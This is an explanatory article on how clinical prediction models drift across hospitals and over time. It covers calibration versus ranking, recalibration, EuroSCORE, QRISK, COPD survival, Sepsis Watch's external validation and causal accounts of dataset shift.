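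The AUCs of seven models for predicting kidney injury stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). Over the same years, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models overpredicted the risk. A model that went on predicting an average of 7.7% would have predicted about a quarter more cases than occurred. The real gap may have been larger, because patients had become older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would have raised the predictions of any model that treats these as risk factors.

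The regressions drifted most. Their overprediction grew over the years, while that of the random forest and the neural network stayed small. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that random forests and neural networks drifted less. It also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, for which a regression with a penalty on large weights did about as well as the random forest.

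For the deaths, Davis attributes the difference between methods to the changing mix of patients. A simple regression may fit most patients well but misjudge the oldest and sickest, and that error matters more as their numbers grow. For kidney injury, the methods diverged as the associations between predictors and outcome changed. The falling rate of kidney injury can't explain the difference, because no method could have learned from the 2003 data that the rate would fall.

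Other comparisons do not consistently favour machine learning. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) cites a Japanese study of about 75,000 hospital admissions in which a penalised regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. In a British study of 1,464 young adults with diabetes, gradient-boosted trees had a slope closer to 1 than regression did (0.98 against 0.90), but a random forest had a slope of 1.41. Choosing a particular type of model therefore does not reliably protect against drift.

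### Why the AUC can stay the same

Bayes' rule splits a patient's log odds into two parts. If π is the prevalence and x stands for the patient's inputs:

log odds of the outcome given x = ln( π / (1 − π) ) + ln( P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome) )

When only prevalence changes, the likelihood ratio for each patient's predictors stays the same, and the baseline log odds change by the same amount for everyone. A fall in prevalence from 7.7% to 6.2% lowers every patient's true log odds by 0.23. The order of patients stays the same, so a model that ranked them correctly still does, but all its probabilities are now too high.

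A model that ranks patients imperfectly also keeps its AUC under prevalence shift. The share of patients with the outcome changes, but the characteristics of patients with and without it do not, so the model's scores have the same distribution in each group as before.

If the calibration slope is 1, an intercept of 0.283 means that the true odds are 1.33 (e^0.283) times the predicted odds. A predicted probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.33 gives odds of 0.33, or a probability of about 25%. With the same intercept, a prediction of 2% corresponds to a true probability of 2.6%, and a prediction of 50% to 57%.

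Many real changes only resemble prevalence shift. For example, a better treatment might lower everyone's odds by the same factor while the same kinds of patients keep arriving. The AUC can then change, but usually not by much. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk and half have a 20% risk, and a new treatment halves everyone's odds. The risks fall to 2.6% and 11.1%, and the AUC falls from 0.671 to 0.668. A model from before the treatment would predict the outcome in 12.5% of patients when only 6.8% would have it, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss this error.

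### Survival with chronic lung disease

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, give an unusually clear example of drift in the intercept alone. They rebuilt a published model of five-year survival with COPD, a progressive disease that makes breathing difficult, using 55,593 English patients diagnosed between January 2004 and September 2012. They then tested it on people diagnosed from then to the end of 2014. For separate tests in London and the North East, they trained versions that excluded earlier patients from the region being tested.

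| Later patients | Number | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 0.793 | 0.283 | 0.994 | 76% | 79% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.803 | 0.455 | 0.934 | 75% | 81% |
| North East | 235 | 0.786 | 0.001 | 1.010 | 75% | 75% |

Across all regions, the slope was almost exactly 1, so the spread of the predictions was right and nearly all the error was in their overall level. The model predicts survival, so the positive intercept means that it underestimated survival and overestimated the risk of death. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of dying had an actual risk of about 16%.

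The North East result is weak evidence that the model stayed accurate there. The region had only 235 patients, so the interval for the intercept is wide, from −0.254 to 0.341, and includes the 0.283 found across all regions.

The researchers could not copy the original model exactly because a measure of lung function was missing for 69% of their patients, compared with 41% in the original study. They therefore measured drift in a close variant of the published model, which doctors do not yet use.

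### EuroSCORE and safer heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 128 centres in eight European countries, and it had an AUC of 0.79, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. A revised version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012, and researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3.

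The original score's predicted probabilities drifted badly in Great Britain and Ireland. Van Calster and colleagues describe results from 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011, in which the AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) covers patients aged 70 and over for a period several years longer. The table compares average predicted mortality with actual mortality at the start and end of each period.

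| Patients | Period | Predicted, start | Died, start | Predicted, end | Died, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2001 to 2011 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 2002/03 to 2015/16 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Aged 80 and over | 2002/03 to 2015/16 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

EuroSCORE already predicted too many deaths in 2001, and the error then grew. Judging roughly from the averages for all adults, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 7% in 2001 and 4% in 2011.

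Patients with the same recorded risk factors must have become more likely to survive, because the average predicted risk rose while the death rate fell. The predictions rose partly because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. If only the prevalence of death had changed, and the patients who died and those who survived had the same risk factors as before, the average prediction would have fallen.

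Jones and colleagues mainly credit better anaesthesia and care around the time of the operation. They also suggest that people of a given age may have become fitter. Changes in which patients had surgery could also have contributed. When doctors began replacing heart valves through a blood vessel, they reserved the procedure for high-risk patients. If this kept some of the frailest people out of the operating theatre, mortality at a given EuroSCORE would have fallen even if surgery had not improved, because the score does not measure frailty directly.

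### Falling rates of heart disease

British doctors use QRISK to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke in people who have not had one, and to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, tested how falling disease rates affect such predictions. They used the records of 3,855,660 people in England, none of whom were taking statins when they entered the study. They trained a model with QRISK3's predictors on people who entered between 1998 and 2009, and tested its five-year predictions on those who entered from 2010 to 2015.

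The model predicted more disease than occurred in the later group. When the researchers added each person's date of entry as a predictor, the average predicted risk fell from 1.28% to 0.83% in women and from 1.91% to 1.27% in men, and most of the error disappeared. The study measured calibration but not AUC. However, the date multiplies the hazard by the same factor for everyone who enters on the same day, so it changes their predicted risks without changing their order.

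The researchers suspected that statins explained the decline, because people could start taking them after entering the study. Doctors need to know a patient's risk without treatment. If statins had caused the decline, lowering the predictions to match would have led doctors to withhold the drug that was keeping disease rates low. The researchers therefore reweighted the data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had started a statin. With this adjustment, adding the date to the model still lowered the average predicted risk by 33% in both sexes. Without it, the reduction was 36% in women and 33% in men.

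The numbers also make statins an unlikely explanation. Only 1% to 2% of people started one each year, and doing so cut their risk by a fifth to a third. If 10% of people took a statin for all five years and their risk fell by 30%, overall risk would fall by about 3%, or somewhat more if those taking statins had started at higher risk. Pate and colleagues did not rule out other drugs, such as those for high blood pressure. Changes in how doctors record disease are less likely to be the main cause, because many of the events came from hospital and death records.

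Regular updates do not necessarily remove this kind of error. QRISK's developers refit it every year, but the data behind QRISK3 go back to 1998. A model that pools all those years without allowing for the fall in disease rates reflects an average rate, which is higher than the current one.

A ten-year risk of 10% or more on QRISK and similar models supports prescribing a statin. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that, among people above that threshold in 2016, 62% of the women and 51% of the men would fall below it after accounting for the trend. That could affect almost 4 million people in England. The estimate depends on the trend being real and continuing, and Pate and colleagues want other researchers to reproduce their findings before doctors change practice.

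### When the slope is wrong too

A change in the overall level of risk leaves the calibration slope at 1, so a slope well below 1 suggests another problem. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports such a slope for a random forest that predicted which patients with thyroid cancer would stop responding to radioactive iodine. On patients from another centre, the model's AUC was close to 0.90, but its slope was 0.304 and the outcome occurred 61% as often as predicted.

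Taken alone, a slope of 0.304 means a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 66%, and a prediction of 10% to about 34%. The AUC can still be high because multiplying all the log odds by a positive number keeps patients in the same order. As with the COVID-19 models, the slope alone cannot show whether the cause was overfitting or predictors that were less informative at the new centre.

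### Treatment thresholds and hospital comparisons

When a model's calibration drifts but its ranking holds, decisions made at a fixed probability are affected, while cutoffs based on rank are not. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of doctors who recommend a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 5%, doctors will recommend biopsies for men whose actual risk is between 5% and 10%, which is below the threshold.

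In heart surgery, overprediction can instead lead doctors to withhold treatment. Patients in their eighties had an average predicted mortality of 15% in 2015/16, but 4.4% died. A surgeon or patient who trusted the prediction might have rejected an operation that was worth the risk.

Drift also distorts comparisons between hospitals. Auditors can divide a hospital's deaths by the number a model predicts for its patients, to avoid penalizing surgeons who take on difficult cases. By 2011, British and Irish hospitals as a group had 37% of the deaths that EuroSCORE predicted. A hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their risk would still have had 26% fewer deaths than predicted, and might have looked safe. Jones and colleagues report that the national audit kept recalibrating EuroSCORE for this reason.

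### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's predictions without rebuilding the model. The simplest method changes only the intercept. A hospital collects recent patients whose outcomes it knows, calculates their log odds with the old model, and adds the same number to each so that the average predicted probability matches the observed rate. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log odds by a second number, which corrects the slope. Both methods keep patients in the same order as long as the multiplier is positive, so the AUC stays the same.

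Intercept recalibration is more general than correcting for a known change in prevalence, although both multiply everyone's odds by one factor. Correcting EuroSCORE only for the fall in mortality between 2001 and 2011 would have multiplied the odds by 0.67 and lowered the average prediction for 2011 from 7.6% to about 5%, still well above the actual 2.8%. Recalibrating on patients from 2011 would have lowered the average prediction to 2.8%, because this method compares deaths with the predictions for the same patients.

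Elayan and colleagues removed almost all the error in the COPD model's intercept by recalibrating it on the later patients. This is nearly automatic, because recalibration sets the average prediction to match those patients. They also ran a harder test, recalibrating only on patients diagnosed between January 2010 and September 2012, who were already in the training data. On later patients, the intercept then fell from 0.283 to about 0.07, and the gap between predicted and observed survival shrank from 3.0 percentage points to less than 1. The original developers could probably have avoided much of the drift by giving more weight to their most recent patients when setting the intercept.

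Recalibration also needs far less data than a new model. In the North East, a model trained only on the 235 local patients had an AUC of 0.73 and a slope of 0.29, while the recalibrated models had AUCs slightly above 0.79. But small samples limit recalibration too. The interval around the North East's intercept, −0.254 to 0.341, is so wide that an adjustment based on those patients could introduce an error as large as the drift seen elsewhere.

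A single factor cannot correct a model if the effects of some predictors have changed more than others. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the extra risk from urgent surgery had stayed fairly stable, while surgery on the aorta in the chest had become less dangerous than the original EuroSCORE model implied. Changing only the model's intercept would therefore leave its predictions too high for that surgery and too low for some other operations. In an audit, a hospital that did many of these aortic operations would look better than it was. Hickey and colleagues recommend refitting the model periodically or letting its weights change over time.

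A correction for a whole country may not suit every region. Adding 0.283 to the COPD model's log odds would leave an error of about 0.17 in London. Elayan and colleagues also cite a model built in a Western population to predict who will develop COPD. It still overestimated the risk in Chinese adults after recalibration.

Long-term predictions take years to check. A model of five-year survival can only be checked against people diagnosed at least five years ago, whose treatment may already be out of date. Extrapolating the trend, as Pate and colleagues did, can reduce the delay, but it assumes that the trend will continue.

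Recalibration can do harm if using a model has changed the outcomes it predicts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that when doctors treat the patients a model identifies as high-risk, some of the predicted events never happen. The model then appears to overpredict, although its estimates of untreated risk may still be right. If a hospital lowers the predictions to match the observed event rate, some patients like those who benefited from treatment will fall below the threshold for receiving it.

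## Sepsis Watch, and how often models keep their performance at new sites

Most of the models described so far ranked patients less accurately, gave less accurate probabilities, or both, at new hospitals or in later years. Duke University's Sepsis Watch largely kept its ability to rank patients by risk. Duke trained it on its own hospital's records from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits by 101,584 adults in 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in northeast Ohio.

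The model is a recurrent neural network that updates each patient's estimated risk every hour. Its 86 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, medications and past diagnoses (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020, *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*).

The preprint of the Ohio study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, defines sepsis as at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture, and a sign of organ damage such as low blood pressure, all occurring together. The researchers excluded anyone who met this definition within an hour of arrival. An alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and each alert suppressed further alerts for eight hours.

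| Emergency department | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Sensitivity at threshold 0.6 | PPV at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 84% | 20% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 82% | 19% |
| Green | 22,893 | 1.0% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 91% | 13% |
| Wadsworth | 12,737 | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 86% | 18% |

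The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity as the threshold moves, so the area under it is roughly the average PPV across all sensitivities. This area depends on how common the outcome is. Although Green had the best AUC, its area under the precision-recall curve was the smallest because so few of its patients had sepsis.

One threshold gave similar sensitivity in all four Summa departments, whereas the second Epic model needed thresholds from 14 to 37, depending on the health system, to catch 60% of cases. But Summa's departments all belong to one system, and the preprint doesn't report calibration.

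### Why the AUC held

Bedoya and colleagues had expected that each new site would probably need a retrained model. Valan and colleagues describe no retraining, and they say a drawback of other sepsis models is that local tuning requires staff and computing power.

How well the AUC held up depends on which Duke figure it is compared with. The preprint's discussion section uses 0.83, which makes the model look better in Ohio than at Duke. Its methods section gives 0.882 for Duke's internal validation, which covered only admitted patients, and 0.943 for a later period. The 0.943 figure is the fairest comparison because it comes from all 39,786 visits to Duke's emergency department over six months of 2018, including those of patients who went home. Against that figure, the AUC was 0.02 to 0.04 lower at Summa's two largest departments and slightly higher at Green. The two studies also counted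 scores somewhat differently, so gaps this small may not mean much.

Sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments. At Duke, sepsis developed in 19.0% of admitted patients and 6.4% of all emergency visits. Bedoya and colleagues attribute the higher AUC for all emergency visits to the many low-risk patients in that group. Such patients explain why the Ohio figures are high, but not why they are close to 0.943, since that figure also includes low-risk patients.

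The shared definition of sepsis is a better explanation. Duke trained and tested the model on the same three criteria that the researchers applied in Ohio, so the target stayed the same, unlike in Michigan's test of the first Epic model. The criteria may also be relatively easy to predict. They resemble SEP-1, the definition under which the second Epic model had its highest AUC at Mass General Brigham. A patient who already has signs of inflammation and organ damage counts as a sepsis case as soon as a doctor orders a blood culture, so part of the model's task is to predict that order.

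The preprint lists the model's inputs without describing how the team matched Summa's records to them, so it is harder to judge how carefully this was done. The vital signs and laboratory results must have been usable, or the AUC would have fallen as it did in Boston when the item numbers changed. The past diagnoses look incomplete. Only 4.8% of Akron's patients had a record of high blood pressure, compared with 29.8% at Duke, and a real difference that large is unlikely because the average age was about 50 at both. If Summa's records did miss most past diagnoses, the model must depend little on them.

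The people who ran the test had a stake in the result. Five of the authors are among the model's named inventors, and three work for Cohere Med, the company that licensed it from Duke. Their stake does not make the numbers wrong, but no independent team has confirmed them yet.

### How often performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 neural networks tested on outside images, and 70 of them (81%) performed worse on those images. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 networks (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). If changing hospitals made no difference, about half of the results would still be lower by chance, so networks do usually get worse. The significant losses in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, of 0.055 to 0.116, were larger than average but not exceptional.

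Models based on a few clinical measurements also tend to lose performance. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,030 validations of models published between 1990 and 2015. The researchers measured the change in AUC as a percentage of the original AUC's margin above 0.5, so a fall from 0.77 to 0.74 is a loss of 0.03 out of 0.27, or 11%. The median loss was also 11%, and the middle half of the results ranged from a 32% loss to a 3% gain. On this scale, Sepsis Watch lost 5% at Akron City and 8% at Barberton.

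The paper's abstract reports that the AUC fell in 81% of validations, but the counts in its results section give 69%. Of the 1,147 validations that had a development AUC for comparison, the AUC fell in 795 and stayed the same or rose in 352. The 81% figure seems to count validations without a development AUC as declines. It also conflicts with the paper's quartiles, which show that the AUC rose by at least 2.7% in a quarter of the comparisons.

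Part of the drop in AUC would also appear in new patients at the original hospital, because many developers report the AUC on the same patients they used to fit the model.

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 suggest that external tests are still uncommon. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 studies, 12 of which reported how well a model ranked patients from outside the data used to develop it. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reports that external tests were becoming more frequent in intensive care, that models generally performed worse in them, and that researchers relied on the same few datasets. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) notes the same reliance in sepsis research.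 Testing ten models on the same public dataset shows how they perform on only one set of patients.

The size of the loss varies widely. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, lists a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 0.92 in the 20 studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in the nine with external validation. Those averages suggest almost no loss, but they come from different models, and the 95% prediction interval for the external studies runs from 0.32 to 0.99.

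Less is known about models that first learn general patterns from very large collections of health records and are then adapted to a particular prediction. One of them, Med-BERT, learned from the records of 28 million patients. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, says the behaviour of such models on unfamiliar groups of patients is poorly characterised. Zheng also cites a review of 84 models, which concluded that most evaluations revealed little about how useful the models were to health systems. Zheng proposes an alternative design and so has a reason to stress these gaps, but models trained on large collections still need to be tested at other hospitals.

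### Tests that nobody ran or published

These figures leave out the models that nobody tested. Of the 1,382 cardiovascular models that Wessler and colleagues tracked, 807 (58%) had no external validation. The tested models had larger development samples, with a median of 2,130 patients compared with 1,227 for the untested ones. Larger samples reduce overfitting, so the untested models would probably do worse on average.

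Some failures may also go unpublished, because a developer whose model does badly at a second hospital can refit or abandon it without reporting the result. If 60 of 100 tested models lost performance and half of those results were never published, readers would see 30 losses among 70 models, or 43% instead of 60%. A summary of the radiology review lists publication bias as a possible limitation. In the summary, Yu and colleagues also advise caution about networks that did better on outside images, because the test set may have been unrepresentative or have overlapped with the training data.

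Independent researchers could bias the figures in the opposite direction. Staff who distrust a model's alerts have more reason to test it than staff who are satisfied. Widely sold products also attract attention, and TechTarget reported that there had been 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools by August 2025. If outsiders mostly test models they already suspect, the published drops in performance will be larger than the typical drop.

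Wessler and colleagues did find that the change in AUC was 9.8 percentage points more favourable in validations published in the same article as the model than in validations by unconnected researchers. After adjustment for how similar the patients were and for other differences between studies, the gap shrank to 5.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 11.9. Selective publication by developers would produce such a gap, but so would outside researchers choosing to test models they already doubted, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

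One way to avoid both problems is to test every model for which suitable data exist. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) did this for 104 models in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, using public records of clinical trials. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in the trial data. About half of this drop occurred because trial participants resemble one another more than ordinary patients do. The researchers separated this effect by calculating the AUC that correct predictions would have given, as van Klaveren and colleagues did for NOCOS.

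Where the trial's patients were similar to the original patients, the median loss was 30% of the margin above 0.5, and about two-thirds of that came from the narrower mix of patients. The remaining 10% or so is close to the 9% that Wessler and colleagues found in published validations on related patients. The comparison is rough because the 9% includes any effect of patient mix, but it gives no sign of many hidden failures among such tests.

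Gulati and colleagues also checked whether the models would improve decisions, using thresholds between half and twice the outcome rate. They found that 91% of the models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one at one or more of these thresholds. Recalibrating or refitting the models made this substantially less likely.

### Passing because the patients are similar

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that a good result at one outside hospital is evidence that a model will work at others. If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is nearly the same at the outside hospital as in the training data, the model's average error will be nearly the same too, however badly it would do elsewhere. A developer who runs only one or two external tests may just have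 tested the model on patients similar to those in the training data.

The researchers examined this in people who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They developed models at some hospitals, tested them at others, and measured how much each pair of hospitals differed in patient characteristics and outcomes. The more two hospitals differed, the larger the average gap between predicted and observed risks tended to be. The rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

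These correlations are less conclusive than they look. Each hospital appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The measure of distance also includes the outcome, and a model that predicts its own hospital's average risk will automatically be miscalibrated where the average is different. The result therefore supports the argument about calibration more than a similar claim about ranking.

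The cardiovascular reviews provide better evidence on ranking. Clinicians working with Wessler and colleagues graded how closely each set of validation patients resembled the original ones. The median loss in ranking performance was 3.7% for closely related patients, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Even for a single model, the logistic version of EuroSCORE, AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 external validations, so a team that ran only one of them could have concluded that the score was excellent or useless.

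By this reasoning, the differences between Ohio and Duke count somewhat in Sepsis Watch's favor. Sepsis was about half as common at Summa as among Duke's emergency visits, Summa's records contained far fewer past diagnoses, and the test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. But four departments in one health system probably share much of their software and many routines, so testing the model in them is closer to one external test than to four. The Ohio results are also little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital that defines sepsis by Sepsis-3 or wants alerts mainly for patients already on its wards.

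## What kind of shift each case was

Most of the failures described so far involved several changes at once. In the table, "patient mix" means the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and "risk given inputs" means P(Y|X).

| Case | What changed | What moved | What suffered | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays, pooled network at Indiana | The hospital's traces in the image no longer predicted pneumonia | Risk given inputs, patient mix | Ranking (AUC 0.931 to 0.815) and probabilities | Equal pneumonia rates across the training hospitals |
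| COVID-19 X-rays, COVIDx model | The image's source no longer predicted the diagnosis | Risk given inputs, patient mix | Ranking (AUC 1.00 to about 0.6) | New data with positive and negative cases from every hospital |
| First Epic model, Michigan | The definition of sepsis and the scores that counted | Outcome definition, probably patient mix | Ranking (AUC 0.76–0.83 to 0.63) | Training on clinical criteria, testing on scores from before treatment |
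| First Epic model, spring 2020 | COVID-19 arrived and planned operations stopped | Patient mix, probably risk given inputs | Alerts (9% to 21% of patients a day) | A new threshold |
| Replica of Epic's model, recurrent network | New diagnosis codes | Recorded inputs and the risk given them | Ranking (AUC 0.729 to 0.525) | Removing or translating the codes |
| Intensive-care mortality, random forest | New item numbers | Recorded inputs and the risk given them | Ranking (largest drop 0.29) | Grouping items by meaning |
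| 4C score, Italy in 2022 | Vaccines, a new variant, treatment and country | Risk given inputs | Probabilities | A lower intercept |
| Kidney injury models | Fewer cases, older patients, changed associations | Prevalence, patient mix, risk given inputs | Probabilities | Recalibration, perhaps refitting |
| EuroSCORE | Safer surgery, older patients | Risk given inputs, patient mix | Probabilities | Recalibration and periodic refitting |
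| COPD survival | Patients lived longer | Risk given inputs, by a similar factor for everyone | Probabilities | A new intercept |
| Sepsis Watch, Ohio | Sepsis was rarer and records had fewer past diagnoses | Prevalence, recorded inputs | Ranking held; probabilities not reported | None for ranking |

Models lost the most ability to rank patients when the recorded data no longer meant what they had in training. The source of an X-ray stopped predicting the diagnosis, or heart rate was recorded under a code number the model had not seen. Recalibration cannot restore that ability, which requires fixing the inputs or training a new model on better data.

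In the 4C, kidney injury, EuroSCORE and COPD cases, the models predicted too many deaths or too much disease but still ranked patients about as well as before. Recalibration would remove most of that error. The first Epic model's result in Michigan fits neither group, because differences in target and timing probably explain most of the gap.

### The same model with less sepsis

The effect of a prevalence shift is the easiest to calculate. At Oregon Health & Science University, the second Epic model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, and 6.4% of patients had sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, 64 have sepsis and the model flags 38 of them. It also flags 112 of the 936 others, so the PPV is about 25%.

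If only 1.8% of patients have sepsis, as at MetroHealth, and nothing else changes, the model flags 11 of the 18 patients with sepsis and 118 of the 982 without it, and the PPV falls to about 8%. Total alerts drop only from about 151 to 129, so staff who tracked that number would see a small decrease even though correct alerts had fallen by 72%.

MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20%, because specificity there was 96%, so a forecast based on prevalence alone would have been far too pessimistic.

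### Why the labels are hard to apply

The X-ray study doesn't meet the definition of prevalence shift, which requires that images with pneumonia look the same in training and in use. In the pooled data, nearly all the images with pneumonia carried Mount Sinai's visual traces, but none of the images from Indiana did. The study does resemble prevalence shift in that pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's images than in NIH's. Finlayson and colleagues list prevalence shift under changes in disease incidence and suggest recalibrating the model, then retraining if necessary.

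In the published counts, the odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. A network that has learned the pooled data well will therefore give an image that looks like Mount Sinai's about 43 times the odds of one that looks like NIH's, even if the lungs are identical. This is correct for the pooled data. At a third hospital, though, some images may happen to resemble Mount Sinai's and others NIH's, and the network could still give them very different odds. Correcting for prevalence cannot fix this error because it differs from image to image. So for a network that can recognise the hospital, the move to Indiana is also concept shift, though the change between NIH and Mount Sinai may look like prevalence shift.

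A new troponin test raises a similar difficulty. If X is the amount of troponin in a patient's blood, the risk given X is unchanged and only the measurement differs. If X is the recorded number, the same number may now correspond to a different risk, which is concept shift. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the repair easier to find. After Asante's change of units, dividing each new result by 1,000 would restore the old scale without any data on outcomes. For a more sensitive test, a laboratory could run samples on both machines and estimate what the old one would have reported, though this would discard the new test's extra information.

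A change in how hospitals record an outcome can also look like a change in how common it is. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Gohil and colleagues, which found that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after new American billing rules took effect. Recorded mortality among these patients fell at the same time, as one would expect if hospitals had begun to count milder cases. A hospital that treated this as prevalence shift would raise everyone's predicted risk, even though its patients were no sicker.

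Researchers can agree on what changed statistically but disagree about the cause. Pate and colleagues found falling rates of heart disease in their English study. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to statins, but most of it remained after Pate and colleagues adjusted for statin use.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker reduce the ambiguity by adding a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z. Besides prevalence shift and annotation shift, they distinguish three changes:

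- **Population shift:** the patients' anatomy differs, for example because they are older.
- **Acquisition shift:** the same anatomy produces a different image, for example on a new scanner.
- **Manifestation shift:** the disease affects the anatomy differently.

Real comparisons can involve all five shifts. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* concludes that all of them were relevant when its model performed worse at new institutions. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients' ages also differed. Any AUC for the third dataset would depend on only two benign masses, so it would be little help in identifying which shift lowered performance.

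### Which way the arrows point

A causal diagram has an arrow from A to B if forcing A to change would change the likelihood of B. Castro, Walker and Glocker begin with the arrow between the image and the label. To find its direction, they suggest imagining that someone edited the image before it was labelled. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so if that result is the label, the disease causes the image. The edit could change a doctor's judgement that the mole looks suspicious, so the image causes the label when the label is that judgement.

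The direction of causation between the inputs and the outcome affects which changes a model can handle. When the inputs cause the outcome, a change in the mix of patients is no reason to expect a different risk for patients with the same inputs. A model that estimates this risk well can be used unchanged, as long as its training data included similar patients. When the disease causes the inputs, its prevalence can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same among patients with the disease and among those without it. Bayes' rule can then correct the predictions.

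For the pneumonia networks, the causal direction between image and label is unclear. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, but the labels came from radiologists' reports, and a radiologist might have written a different report if the image had been edited. Radiologists may also have known the patient's blood results. This matters in practice because Mount Sinai's labels included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore be annotation shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker see no clear remedy for that except adjusting the labels or redoing some of them.

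Many clinical scores mix the two directions, so a single label for the whole score would hide the difference between its predictors. The 4C score, for example, includes age, which affects the risk of death, and C-reactive protein, which rises because of inflammation.

Butler and colleagues add a variable for the hospital or period to a causal diagram and draw arrows from it to everything that differs between settings. If the only arrow goes to the disease, correcting for prevalence is enough. If it goes to the image, the remedy is to standardise the images or retrain the model. In the pneumonia study, arrows went from the hospital to both, which created a link between image and diagnosis that was unrelated to the lungs.

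Removing either arrow would break that link. Zech and colleagues removed the arrow to the disease by using a cohort in which both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. Removing the arrow to the image would have been much harder, because traces of the hospital were spread across the image.

Treatment can also depend on the hospital. In an invented example from Butler and colleagues, one clinic prescribes the dementia drug donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, while another prescribes it at the first signs. In a model trained at the first clinic, a prescription predicts that severe dementia is near, so the model overestimates the risk at the second. Butler and colleagues would leave the prescription out and rely on a biological marker. The same reasoning applies to the antibiotic orders in the first Epic model. Leaving out such an input usually reduces accuracy at the original hospital,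 but the loss can be small, as it was for the timing inputs in Pike's intensive-care models.

Admission policy is easier to overlook because it determines who is in the data. Butler and colleagues imagine a hospital that admits only severe cases. Some patients with both asthma and heart failure are admitted because of their asthma, so their heart failure is milder on average than that of patients without asthma. A model trained there would predict a lower risk of readmission for heart failure in patients with asthma. The pattern would be weaker at a hospital with looser admission rules. Developers could correct for this selection by giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to be admitted, but they would need data on people the hospital turned away.

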